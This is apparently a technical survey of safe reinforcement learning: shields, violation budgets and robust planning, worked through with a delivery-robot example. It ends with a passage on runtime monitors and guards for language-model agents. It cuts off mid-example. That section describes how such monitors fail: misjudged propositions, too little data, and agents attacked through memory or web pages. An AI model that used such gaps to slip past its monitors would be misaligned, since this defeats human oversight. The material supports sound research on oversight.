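It is hard to compute a plan that considers every belief the agent might later hold. *Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) simplifies the problem by choosing the physical action as if the agent will soon know its state. The agent then measures its state if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to problems where the transition probabilities are known only as intervals.

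When the probabilities are uncertain, the worst case depends on whether the agent measures its state. In one example, an action leads to one of two hidden states. The right response earns 0.8 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the wrong response earns nothing. If the agent measures, the worst case is that it always lands in the first state, where it earns 0.8 minus the cost of measuring. If it doesn't measure, the worst case is a 56% probability of the first state, because either response then earns only about 0.44 on average. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.36.

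Greater model uncertainty can also make an agent look less often. Suppose a risky action earns 1 in a lucky state and loses 1 in an unlucky one, a safe action earns nothing, and looking reveals the state but reduces the reward by 0.2. If the probability of the unlucky state is at most 70%, the agent should look, because it then earns at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average. If that probability could be as high as 90%, looking would earn 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 in the worst case, so the agent takes the safe action without looking. This makes sense against a real opponent, but it is a poor rule when the range of probabilities only reflects a lack of data, because the agent then never finds out that the unlucky state is less likely than the worst case.

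Krale and colleagues' remedy is to choose physical actions for the worst case but allow extra measurements when they would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. If each measurement subtracts c from the reward and the discount factor is γ, the extra measurements lower the worst-case return by at most c/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for c = 0.01 and γ = 0.95.

The method can handle a drone model with 39,204 states, which earlier robust methods could not solve. Drones using it reached their goal more often than drones using simpler methods that ignored how measuring changes the worst-case probabilities, but they also measured more. After subtracting the penalty for measuring, one of the simpler methods scored slightly higher. The true worst case was too hard to compute, so the tests used the worst-case probabilities for a fully visible model. They therefore don't show how the drones would perform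 in the true worst case.

Active measuring doesn't by itself enforce a safety limit, because the robot weighs the penalty for looking against the reward. An operator who wants the robot to look whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance of danger has to add that as a separate rule.

### Training controllers against the worst case

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, let a neural network work out what a controller needs to remember. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

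1. Take one POMDP from the uncertainty set, compute a reasonably good policy for it, and train a recurrent neural network, one with an internal memory, to imitate that policy.
2. Group similar memory states of the network together to get a finite-state controller.
3. Compute a bound on the controller's worst-case cost across the whole uncertainty set.
4. Find probabilities that are especially bad for this controller, and use them for the next round of training.

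Training may not find the best controller, but the bound in step 3 holds for any controller it produces. The bound can be too cautious because it allows the worst-case probabilities to depend on the controller's memory. In an aircraft task, the agent had to avoid another plane while the pilot's responsiveness was uncertain. The median worst-case cost over 20 training runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier solver. An agent that could see everything would still have a worst-case cost of 94.2. On another task, the earlier solver did better with three memory nodes but got worse with nine.

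The 2025 method from Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues applies when the true model is one of a finite list and does not change. In their main example, an agent must get past an obstacle in one of three places, but it can only detect whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller trained for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other places. Their method produced a controller with two memory nodes that limits the risk of a hit to about 2% for all three places.

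The method alternates between finding the model on which the current controller performs worst and improving the controller on that model. It merges the transitions that models share, so it doesn't have to check every model separately. This let it handle a list of about 131,000 models. Within the same hour, the best competing method achieved only 64% of its worst-case reward on that list, and training on randomly chosen models instead of the worst ones also gave much poorer results. The advantage is less clear for shorter lists. On two of the three smaller benchmarks, a controller trained on just ten of the models did as well as or better than one trained on the full list.

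## Enforcing the constraint while the agent learns and acts

The methods so far check a policy before the agent uses it. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, and early on it tries actions almost at random, so a proof about one policy doesn't cover the agent as it learns. An engineer can try to keep the agent within its limit by changing its rewards or restricting its actions.

### Adjusting a penalty during training

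Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty from the reward, but the training program sets the size of the penalty instead of a person. The agent maximises

expected reward − w · (risk − limit)

After each round of training, the program raises the weight w if the risk was above the limit and lowers it if the risk was below the limit, but never to less than zero.

Suppose the delivery robot's true collision risk per errand is 8% on the short route and 1% on the long one, and the short route saves ten minutes. Always taking the short route is then the better policy until w reaches 10/0.07, or about 143 minutes per collision. If w starts at 0 and the program changes it by 1,000 times the excess risk, each round on the short route adds 30. The robot spends its first five rounds at 8% risk. In the sixth, w is 150, so the robot takes the long route. That lowers w by 40, and the robot switches back. In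 the long run it takes the short route in four rounds out of seven, so its risk averages exactly 5% but is 8% in each of those four rounds.

Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, and some damp the swings. *PID-Lagrangian* methods adjust the weight much as cruise control adjusts a car's speed, and *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) named them among the most successful approaches of the time. But the penalty still grows only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods often work well in experiments but can't provably guarantee safety at any given time. They are better suited to training in a simulator, where collisions do no harm, than to training on a street.

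### Blocking actions

The alternative is a shield, which restricts the agent's choices to those compatible with the specification. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or replace any action the agent chooses that isn't permitted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) built shields for learning agents from temporal logic specifications. The shield doesn't depend on the agent's learning algorithm, which may be far more complicated than the safety rule. However, it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the paper's tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better.

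Like the shield for hidden states, this classical shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid violations with certainty from every state the action might lead to. It never blocks an agent that is already safe in this strict sense.

Neither of the delivery robot's routes is certain to be safe. One way to adapt the shield is to permit only the safest action in each state. The robot would then always take the long route, even though the operator accepts a 5% risk.

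### Why a limit on each step isn't enough

If a shield allows some risk but tests each action separately, the agent's overall risk can exceed the limit. Such a shield permits an action if the risk stays within the limit, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the robot's operator relaxed the limit to 7%. One short trip followed by the long route has a worst-case risk of 6.1%, so the shield permits the short route. If the robot comes back to the start, the shield applies the same test and permits the short route again. A robot that takes the short route every time passes every test, but its worst-case risk is 8.0%.

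*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a widely used family of shields has this flaw. These shields block an action if it is riskier than the safest one by more than a set margin. In a battery-management task, one such shield left the agent with a 47.9% chance of failure whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%, the same as with no shield.

Adding a memory of past risk helps, but the shield still lacks information about what the robot would have done in other situations. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot east or west with equal probability. Each side has a street with no risk and a faster street with a 10% risk of collision. A robot that takes the faster street on only one side has an overall risk of 5%, while one that takes it on both sides has a risk of 10%. When a robot picks the faster street in the east, the shield has no information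 about which street the robot would have picked in the west. If the shield permits the faster street on both sides, robots that take it on both will exceed the limit. If it blocks the faster street on either side, it interferes with robots that take it only on that side and were already within the limit.

Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both keep every agent safe and avoid interfering with agents that are already safe.

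A shield can still permit the faster street only in the east, for example. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't permit anything more without becoming unsafe. To approach such a shield, they start by permitting only the safest actions. When the agent proposes a new choice, the shield blocks it for the rest of that run. After the run, the program permits the choice if the shield would still be safe for every agent. Permitting it mid-run would break the guarantee, because the shield would then permit the faster street on whichever side the robot happened to be.

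In one drone task, an agent that ignored safety crashed in 24% of runs. With a crash limit of 5%, a rule permitting only the safest actions allowed 20.7% of the agent's choices, while the new shield allowed 25.4% and had a crash rate of 4.9%. With a limit of 20%, the new shield allowed 53.8% and had a crash rate of 16%. The order in which the agent proposes its choices matters, because a useless choice allowed early can use up risk that would be needed to allow a useful one later. All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

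### A violation budget

The agent can also supply the missing information. Before the dispatcher decides, the robot could declare that it will accept a 10% risk in the east and none in the west. This averages 5%, so the shield can accept the declaration and then enforce it. The impossibility result doesn't apply, because it concerns shields that see only the agent's choices and the path so far.

A violation budget is the probability of breaking the specification that the agent is still allowed from the present point on. The idea of carrying a budget in the state is older. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites Sauté RL, a 2022 method that adds the remaining safety budget to the state to keep costs within a limit almost surely. That budget falls as costs occur, whereas a violation budget is a probability that the agent divides among the situations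 it might reach next.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield of this kind for MDPs with known probabilities. In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended it to robust MDPs. The robust shield has three parts.

1. **An upper bound on the violation probability.** For each state s, the engineer computes a number β(s) that is at least the worst-case probability of a violation when the agent acts as safely as possible. It is 1 wherever the agent has already broken the specification. Everywhere else it must be at least as large as the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, with β in place of x.

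2. **A budget for each next state.** The budget y starts at the operator's limit, 5% for the robot. At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a budget v(s′) for every state it might reach. Each v(s′) must lie between β(s′) and 1. When the agent arrives in s′, v(s′) becomes its new budget.

3. **A rule for permitted mixtures.** The agent may choose at random among several such proposals. The shield permits a mixture if the worst-case average of the next budget is no higher than the current one:

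   Σ ρ(a, v) · max over P ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v(s′) ≤ y

   Here ρ(a, v) is the probability of choosing action a with budgets v, and the outer sum covers all the proposals in the mixture.

The budget may rise in some next states, as long as it doesn't rise on average under any probabilities in the uncertainty set. The budget is 1 after a violation, so the chance of a violation can't exceed 5%, by the same argument as for the certificates for continuous systems.

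The lower limit on v(s′) ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice, because a budget of at least β(s′) is enough to take the safest action from s′.

### The robot's shield

The bound β is 0% after a delivery, 100% after a collision and 1% at the start, where the long route is the safest choice. In the worst case consistent with the 200 recorded trips, a short trip has a 5.8% chance of ending in a collision and a 27.2% chance of ending in a return.

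Suppose the robot reserves the smallest possible budget, 1%, for a return. A short trip then uses 0.058 + 0.272 × 0.01, or 6.07%. The long route uses 1%. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, the rule requires

6.07q + 1 × (1 − q) ≤ 5

so q can be at most 4/5.07, or about 0.788. Rounding down to stay within the limit, the robot may try the short route first on 78% of errands. If it comes back to the start, its budget is 1%, and the shield permits only the long route.

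The robot can also reserve more for a return, but then it has to take the short route less often at first. The last column uses the point estimates from the 200 trips.

| Budget after a return | Highest probability of starting with the short route | Permitted after a return | Errands that end in a delivery by the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.8% | Long only | 59% |
| 5% | 64.9% | The same mixture again | 57% |
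| 8% | 57.4% | Always short | 56% |

All three policies have a worst-case risk of 5%. The last is the policy from the earlier calculation, in which the robot chose a route at the start and kept to it. The shield allows all three, so the agent can learn which earns the most reward.

In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplified the choice of budgets by having the agent pick only the mixture of actions. The program then adds the same amount to β for every possible next state, capping the result at 1. This is safe but wastes some of the budget. With a 64.9% chance of the short route, the robot's budget after a return would be about 1.7% instead of 5%, because most of the spare budget would go to the "delivered" state, where the robot has no use for it.

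### What the guarantees assume

The safety theorem covers safety formulas, such as "never collide", but not a requirement that a delivery happen eventually, with no deadline. It assumes that β is within the limit at the start and that the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty set. When the intervals are estimated from data, the second assumption holds only with a stated confidence, 95% for the robot.

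The shield needs only a simplified model of the task that keeps what matters for safety, as long as that model has finitely many states.

The second theorem concerns reward. For every safe policy, the shield permits another that earns almost as much. This requires some room between β and the limit at the start, and rewards with a known bound. If e is the largest error in β, p is the limit and total rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

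ε = e / (e + p − β(start))

If the robot's β were too high by 0.1 percentage points, ε would be 0.001/0.040, or 2.5%. With rewards between −60 and 60 minutes, the loss would be at most three minutes per errand. If β is exact, the loss is zero.

The reward theorem also assumes that the history of the simplified model determines the full history. Otherwise a safe policy might rely on information that the shield doesn't have.

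These losses are relative to policies that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set. The operator also needs to know how much reward the robot loses relative to the best policy that is safe in the real environment. The bound on that loss is much weaker because it grows with the width of the intervals and the length of a run. If the robot's point estimates are right, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most about three quarters of the largest possible difference in reward. For larger models, the paper's general formula for the length of a run gives 100 billion steps for ten states and a smallest transition probability of 10%. The bound shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the reward lost to a shield at a realistic sample size can only be measured by experiment.

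### How the robust shield performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested three environments in two variants each.

| Environment | What earns reward | Requirement | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keeping the buffer from running empty | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | The same | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
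| Grid with bombs | Reaching coloured areas | Never step on a bomb | 50% |
| Grid with bombs, variant | The same | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 99% |
| Pacman | Collecting coins | Never meet the ghost | 95% |
| Slippery Pacman | The same | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

In Pacman, the simplified model keeps the shield small. The maze has 28 free cells, so the coins alone have up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements, but the shield ignores the coins and needs only 4,624 states. The reward theorem still applies, since Pacman's path determines which coins are left. The theorem doesn't seem to cover the second streaming task, where the buffer changes at random and the shield doesn't track it.

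The researchers used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and built the intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They then trained agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, under four shields. One used the true probabilities. Another used point estimates and treated them as exact. The other two were robust; one was given the model's graph in advance, and the other had to learn it.

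With small and moderate samples, agents under the point-estimate shield often missed the required probability while earning a high reward, as in the Pacman task. Agents under the robust shields met the requirement but earned less when data were scarce. With the smallest samples, it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield because no policy met the limit in the worst case. As the samples grew, results under the robust shields approached those under the shield that used the true probabilities.

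The tests support the theory, but they are a weak check on the safety figures. Each measured safety rate came from 15 test runs, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a policy that is safe 95% of the time from a slightly worse one. Four of the six requirements also had to hold only half the time, far below what most operators would call safe. The shield protects the agent during training, but nothing did so while the simulator collected the data, and on a real street someone would first have to make those trips unprotected.

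### Updating the shield as data arrive

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data during training instead. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It starts with a very cautious shield, and after every 1,000 runs the program updates the intervals and rebuilds the shield.

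A robust shield blocks both actions known to be dangerous and actions that haven't been tried enough to establish their risk, so the agent never collects the data that could show the second kind is safe. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end of the interval and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it.

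The researchers keep the robust shield by default, but in 5% of steps the agent takes a random action from the full list, including actions that the shield would block. In two of the five test environments, agents that explored only permitted actions failed to find better routes. Because of these random actions, the method gives no guarantee during training. It also tests each step separately, without counting past risk, which makes it vulnerable to the repeated short trips described above.

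The adaptive shield still helped a great deal in some environments. In one, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the trained agent crashed in 99.2% of runs, despite a strong penalty for crashing. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in 3.9%, but its average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5% and earned an average reward of 19.9, so much of the lost reward was due to missing data.

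In four of the five environments, the final policy's risk was below the shield's 5% threshold. In the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the risk was 8.3%. The agent had settled early on a mediocre route that looked safe only because the agent had flown it so often. The robust shield kept the agent on that route because the alternatives had wider intervals.

A shield's effect can also depend on how far ahead it looks. In a test with two roads, the more rewarding one led to an unsafe state in 40.1% of runs. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take that road, while those that looked at least 100 steps ahead kept the agent on the safe one.

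*ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. It gives each state a risk budget, as the robust shield does, but the budget is an expected discounted cost instead of a probability. Its guarantees are only approximate.

### Learning from a fixed record

If experimenting is too dangerous, the agent may have to learn only from existing data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) starts from a dataset that an older policy produced. An existing method, SPIBB, improves on that policy where there are enough data and copies it elsewhere, so the result is safe only if the older policy was safe.

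The new method builds intervals from the dataset and uses them to compute each action's worst-case probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. It removes every action whose worst-case probability is below a threshold and divides the probability the older policy assigned to that action equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves the policy using only permitted actions. If the older policy took a forbidden shortcut 20% of the time and two permitted actions remain, each gains 10 percentage points.

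The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, with 90% confidence in the intervals. With little data, the shielded versions did better on average, and the gain was larger in the worst 1% of runs. In the biggest benchmark, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the two versions performed about equally.

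Scarce data also made the shielded agents more cautious. On FrozenLake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield guarantees with high confidence that each permitted action leaves the agent able to meet the threshold from that point on, but it doesn't guarantee that the run as a whole will meet it.

### Keeping as many actions as possible

An engineer can instead compute the permitted actions for every state once, in advance, so that the agent meets the specification whichever of them it chooses. Researchers call this a permissive policy. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) find the permissive policy that keeps the most actions while meeting the specification for all probabilities within the intervals. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program with a yes-or-no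 variable for each action in each state.

In states where the agent had a choice, a single robust policy kept 24–50% of the actions, while the permissive policies kept 67–99.98%. The largest model, with 113,036 states, took three seconds to solve, while computing the single policy in PRISM took almost eight minutes. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, since a vehicle model with just 567 states took 43 minutes with the faster of the two formulations.

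Counting actions treats them all as equally valuable, so the program may keep ten useless actions and drop the one that saves time. Huynh and colleagues note that weighting the actions can correct this if someone knows the agent's preferences. Their permissive policies also have no memory and cover only agents that choose without randomness. The delivery robot example shows the drawbacks of these limits.

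| Type of shield | With a 5% limit | With a 7% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safest action only | Long | Long |
| Separate test of each step | Long | Short every time, with a worst case of 8.0% |
| Permissive policy | Long | Long |
| Violation budget | Short with a probability of up to 78.8%, then long | Short, then short again with a probability of up to 67%, then long |

A permissive policy without memory can't permit the short route just once, so it has to forbid that route under either limit. Only the budget uses the whole allowance without exceeding it. If a robot cannot store a budget or randomise, a permissive policy is a safer substitute than testing each step separately, which can break the limit.

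### When no action is permitted

With a violation budget, the agent can lack a safe option only before it starts. If β at the start is above the limit, no policy is safe in the worst case, and the engineer can't build the shield. The operator then has the same options as after any other failed check. Once the agent is running, the safest choice is always within the budget. If the agent proposes a mixture that isn't permitted, the program of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces it with a safe one computed in advance.

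Shields that test each step separately can run out of permitted actions, because the agent may reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shields of Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. then permit the safest action and any others almost as safe. This is sensible, since the agent has to do something, but the stated limit no longer holds. In the aircraft test, the shield operated in this mode most of the time. Operators should record how often this happens and treat a high rate as a failed check.

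A robot that stops in the middle of a crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on. The model should therefore include an emergency action separately, with its own risks. A good emergency action also makes the shield less restrictive. Suppose the robot could call a human driver whenever it returned to the start, and the rest of the errand then had a collision risk of at most 0.5%. A short trip would use slightly less of the budget, so the robot could start with the short route on 81% of errands instead of 78.8%.

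## Applying the method to general-purpose AI agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses each action and other software carries it out, for example by running code, clicking on a web page or sending an email. A shield for a robot relies on a list of states and the possible transitions between them. Nobody has such a list for a language-model agent, because a state would have to include every file, web page and conversation that could affect the outcome. Developers can still check every action, because it passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, but they usually lack a model that predicts its consequences.

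### Rules for single actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. A rule consists of a trigger, conditions and a response. For an agent that can make bank transfers, one rule is:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to confirm.

When the trigger occurs, the program checks the conditions and, if all are true, carries out the response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and let it choose again. A change in the surroundings or the end of a task can also be a trigger.

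Each condition is a short function that reads the user's instruction and the run so far and returns true or false. A rule can therefore depend on earlier events, as a temporal logic formula can, but the developer has to write the code that tracks those events. The rules contain no probabilities and make no predictions.

How well a rule works depends on its conditions. In one test, an agent controlling a simulated household robot plans to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Just before the agent pours, the rule stops it because the laptop isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. If the list is incomplete, the rule will sometimes stop the agent unnecessarily, but this is usually better than allowing a harmful action. A rule that searches code for a known deletion command has the opposite weakness, since it misses code that deletes files in some other way.

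Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's code didn't contain the fault the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. The rules did worst on code that leaks secrets through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes, flagging 3 of 25 programs.

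In the household tests, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took a few milliseconds. But the people who wrote these rules had detailed descriptions of the risks, which an operator won't have for dangers nobody has thought of.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1, now an old language model, write the rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the unsafe cases in the household tests. One rule banned all pouring, even for watering plants. Another protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Newer models would probably write better rules, but the instruction behind the pouring rule was itself vague.

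### Rules taken from policy documents

An organisation may already have hundreds of written rules that its agents should follow. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, turn such documents into temporal logic and use a second agent to enforce them:

1. A language model extracts individual policies from documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, and translates each into a formula in linear temporal logic.
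2. The model splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result.
3. The program groups the rules by action, so that a request to delete data brings up only the rules relevant to deletion.
4. When the protected agent proposes an action, the guard decides which of the propositions in those rules are true. It can search the agent's history, put yes-or-no questions to a smaller model, or call a content moderation service.
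5. The guard checks each formula and combines the results into a score.

Each rule has a weight, which the program learns from actions labelled safe or unsafe. Let W₁ be the total weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts, and W₀ the total if it doesn't. The score for acting is

P(act) = exp(W₁) / (exp(W₁) + exp(W₀))

and the guard permits the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least some threshold ε.

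Suppose that deleting a customer's record without confirmation would break one rule, of weight 2, and that ε is −0.1. The difference is −0.76, which is below ε, so the guard blocks the deletion. If the rule's weight were only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05, and the guard would permit the deletion although it breaks the rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing them all strictly would block too many harmless actions. As a result, a rule written as a strict formula may not be strict in practice. P(act) is not the probability of a safe outcome, so an operator can't compare it with a requirement such as 95%.

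The researchers tested the guard on recorded runs of web agents. The unsafe runs came from attacks on the agent's memory or on the web pages it visited. The guard classified about 91% of runs correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones, and identified 90% of the broken rules. GPT-4o, given the whole policy at once, classified about 75% of runs correctly and identified 32% of the broken rules.

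The results were weaker when the guard advised an agent during tasks. The share of successful tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and from 68% to 81% on a map site. Even with the guard, about a fifth to a half of the successful tasks on each of the six sites broke the policy.

The formal part of the guard can work perfectly and still give the wrong answer. If the smaller model fails to recognise a file as personal data, the checker will conclude that sending the file breaks no rule about personal data. Errors also add up. If a rule depends on five propositions and the model judges each correctly 98% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time. The delivery robot's camera can make similar mistakes, but its engineer can at least test it on the streets where the robot will drive. A general-purpose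 agent has no fixed set of situations in which to test the model.

### Estimating a Markov model from recorded runs

Some actions are harmless in themselves but make a later violation likely. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate this risk from records of the agent's past behaviour. In their main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

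1. Choose the yes-or-no facts that matter, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state, so there are at most eight.
2. Record runs of the agent, translate every step into one of these states, and count the transitions. In the example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 cases out of 184, or 17%.
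3. Add one to the count of every transition that could happen, so that the model doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible. After 30 visits to a state with four possible successors, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.
4. Use the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.
5. While the agent works, look up the probability for its current state. If it is below a threshold, stop the agent or add a warning to the language model's instructions.

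For example, suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on switches it off 70% of the time and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once outside, it is equally likely to return in time or to break the limit. If it returns, the stove is still on and the agent faces the same choice again. The probability x of a violation is then 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5x), which gives x = 17.6%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would already intervene in the kitchen, because the probability of staying safe is only 82%.

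The estimated model is a Markov chain, which has no separate actions. Its probabilities combine the agent's decisions with the way its surroundings respond. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how the language model decides, but the estimates apply only to that agent. In an MDP, the transition probabilities stay the same when the policy changes, whereas here a new language model or even new instructions could make the old recordings misleading.

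The *ProbGuard* researchers tested the monitor on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini for simulated household tasks.

| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
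| Warn the language model | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model worked better on both measures than stopping it at a threshold of 50%. However, the model can ignore a warning, so only stopping it enforces a limit. At the strictest setting for stopping, though, the agent finished only about a tenth of its tasks.

The researchers also tried the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. With a threshold of 70%, one warning came 38.66 seconds before, but the monitor also flagged every safe run, so the long warning time means little.

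The method can provide a PAC guarantee, but none of these figures comes with one because the tests used only 30 recorded runs for each model. The household models would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to get within 10 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence. For driving, a less demanding calculation requires 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that transitions nobody has seen are impossible. Confidence intervals would show how little 30 runs can establish. If none of the 30 runs included an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

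More recordings would narrow the intervals but wouldn't prepare the monitor for new tasks. A PAC guarantee covers runs that resemble the recorded ones, and people use general-purpose agents because they can do things they haven't done before. If all the recordings show an agent cooking, they don't show how it would behave when asked to repair the stove. The monitor would still look up "stove on, in the kitchen" and return a probability based on the cooking runs. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that leaving relevant history out of the states can bias the estimates, and that its bound doesn't cover this error.

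Developers can get the strongest assurance for constraints on events that software defines. If every bank transfer has to go through one function, a rule in that function can reliably require confirmation for transfers above $100. No function corresponds to "damaging the user's finances", so a constraint against that needs a model of the effects of the agent's actions.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

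In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such models even for very capable AI systems. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would rest on three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

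The delivery robot already has all three: its interval MDP, the 95% requirement and the worst-case calculation. The proposal has a more ambitious range of applications, including household robots, medical diagnosis, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and climate interventions.

The argument for this approach starts from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Good test results also apply only to conditions similar to those tested. A self-driving car may complete a million miles safely and then become less safe because human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

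The verifier can examine the whole AI system or check each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs doesn't require understanding how the AI works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
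| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks that recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
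| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
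| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The three scales are independent, so a level 3 world model does not correspond to a level 3 verifier. Only verifiers at level 8 or above count as providing strong guarantees. The robot's worst-case calculation would be at level 9 if its intervals are correct. The specification in *ShieldAgent* is close to level 4 because it combines logic with models that judge the propositions. However, the guard has no world model, and its evidence consists of tests.

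Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to monitor whether the world model still fits what the AI observes. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system should take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They suggest developers could approve a system for a limited period and require new verification before it continues. This shortens the period that the world model has to cover.

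### A bound for when nobody knows which theory is right

Many theories may fit the available data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. Always following the most alarmed member would be safe, but then one absurd theory could block every action. They propose following the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

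The method starts with a prior probability for each theory. As data come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. The updated figure is the theory's posterior probability. The program ranks the theories by their posteriors and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

where α is a small number that the developer chooses. The highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories is the bound. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is valid at every step of the run.

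For example, an agent might be about to delete some old files. There are four theories about the files, each with a prior probability of 25%.

| Theory | Posterior after looking around | Chance that deletion does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 70% | 0.1% |
| One team uses them occasionally | 20% | 1% |
| A monthly report depends on them | 8% | 30% |
| They are the only backup | 2% | 90% |

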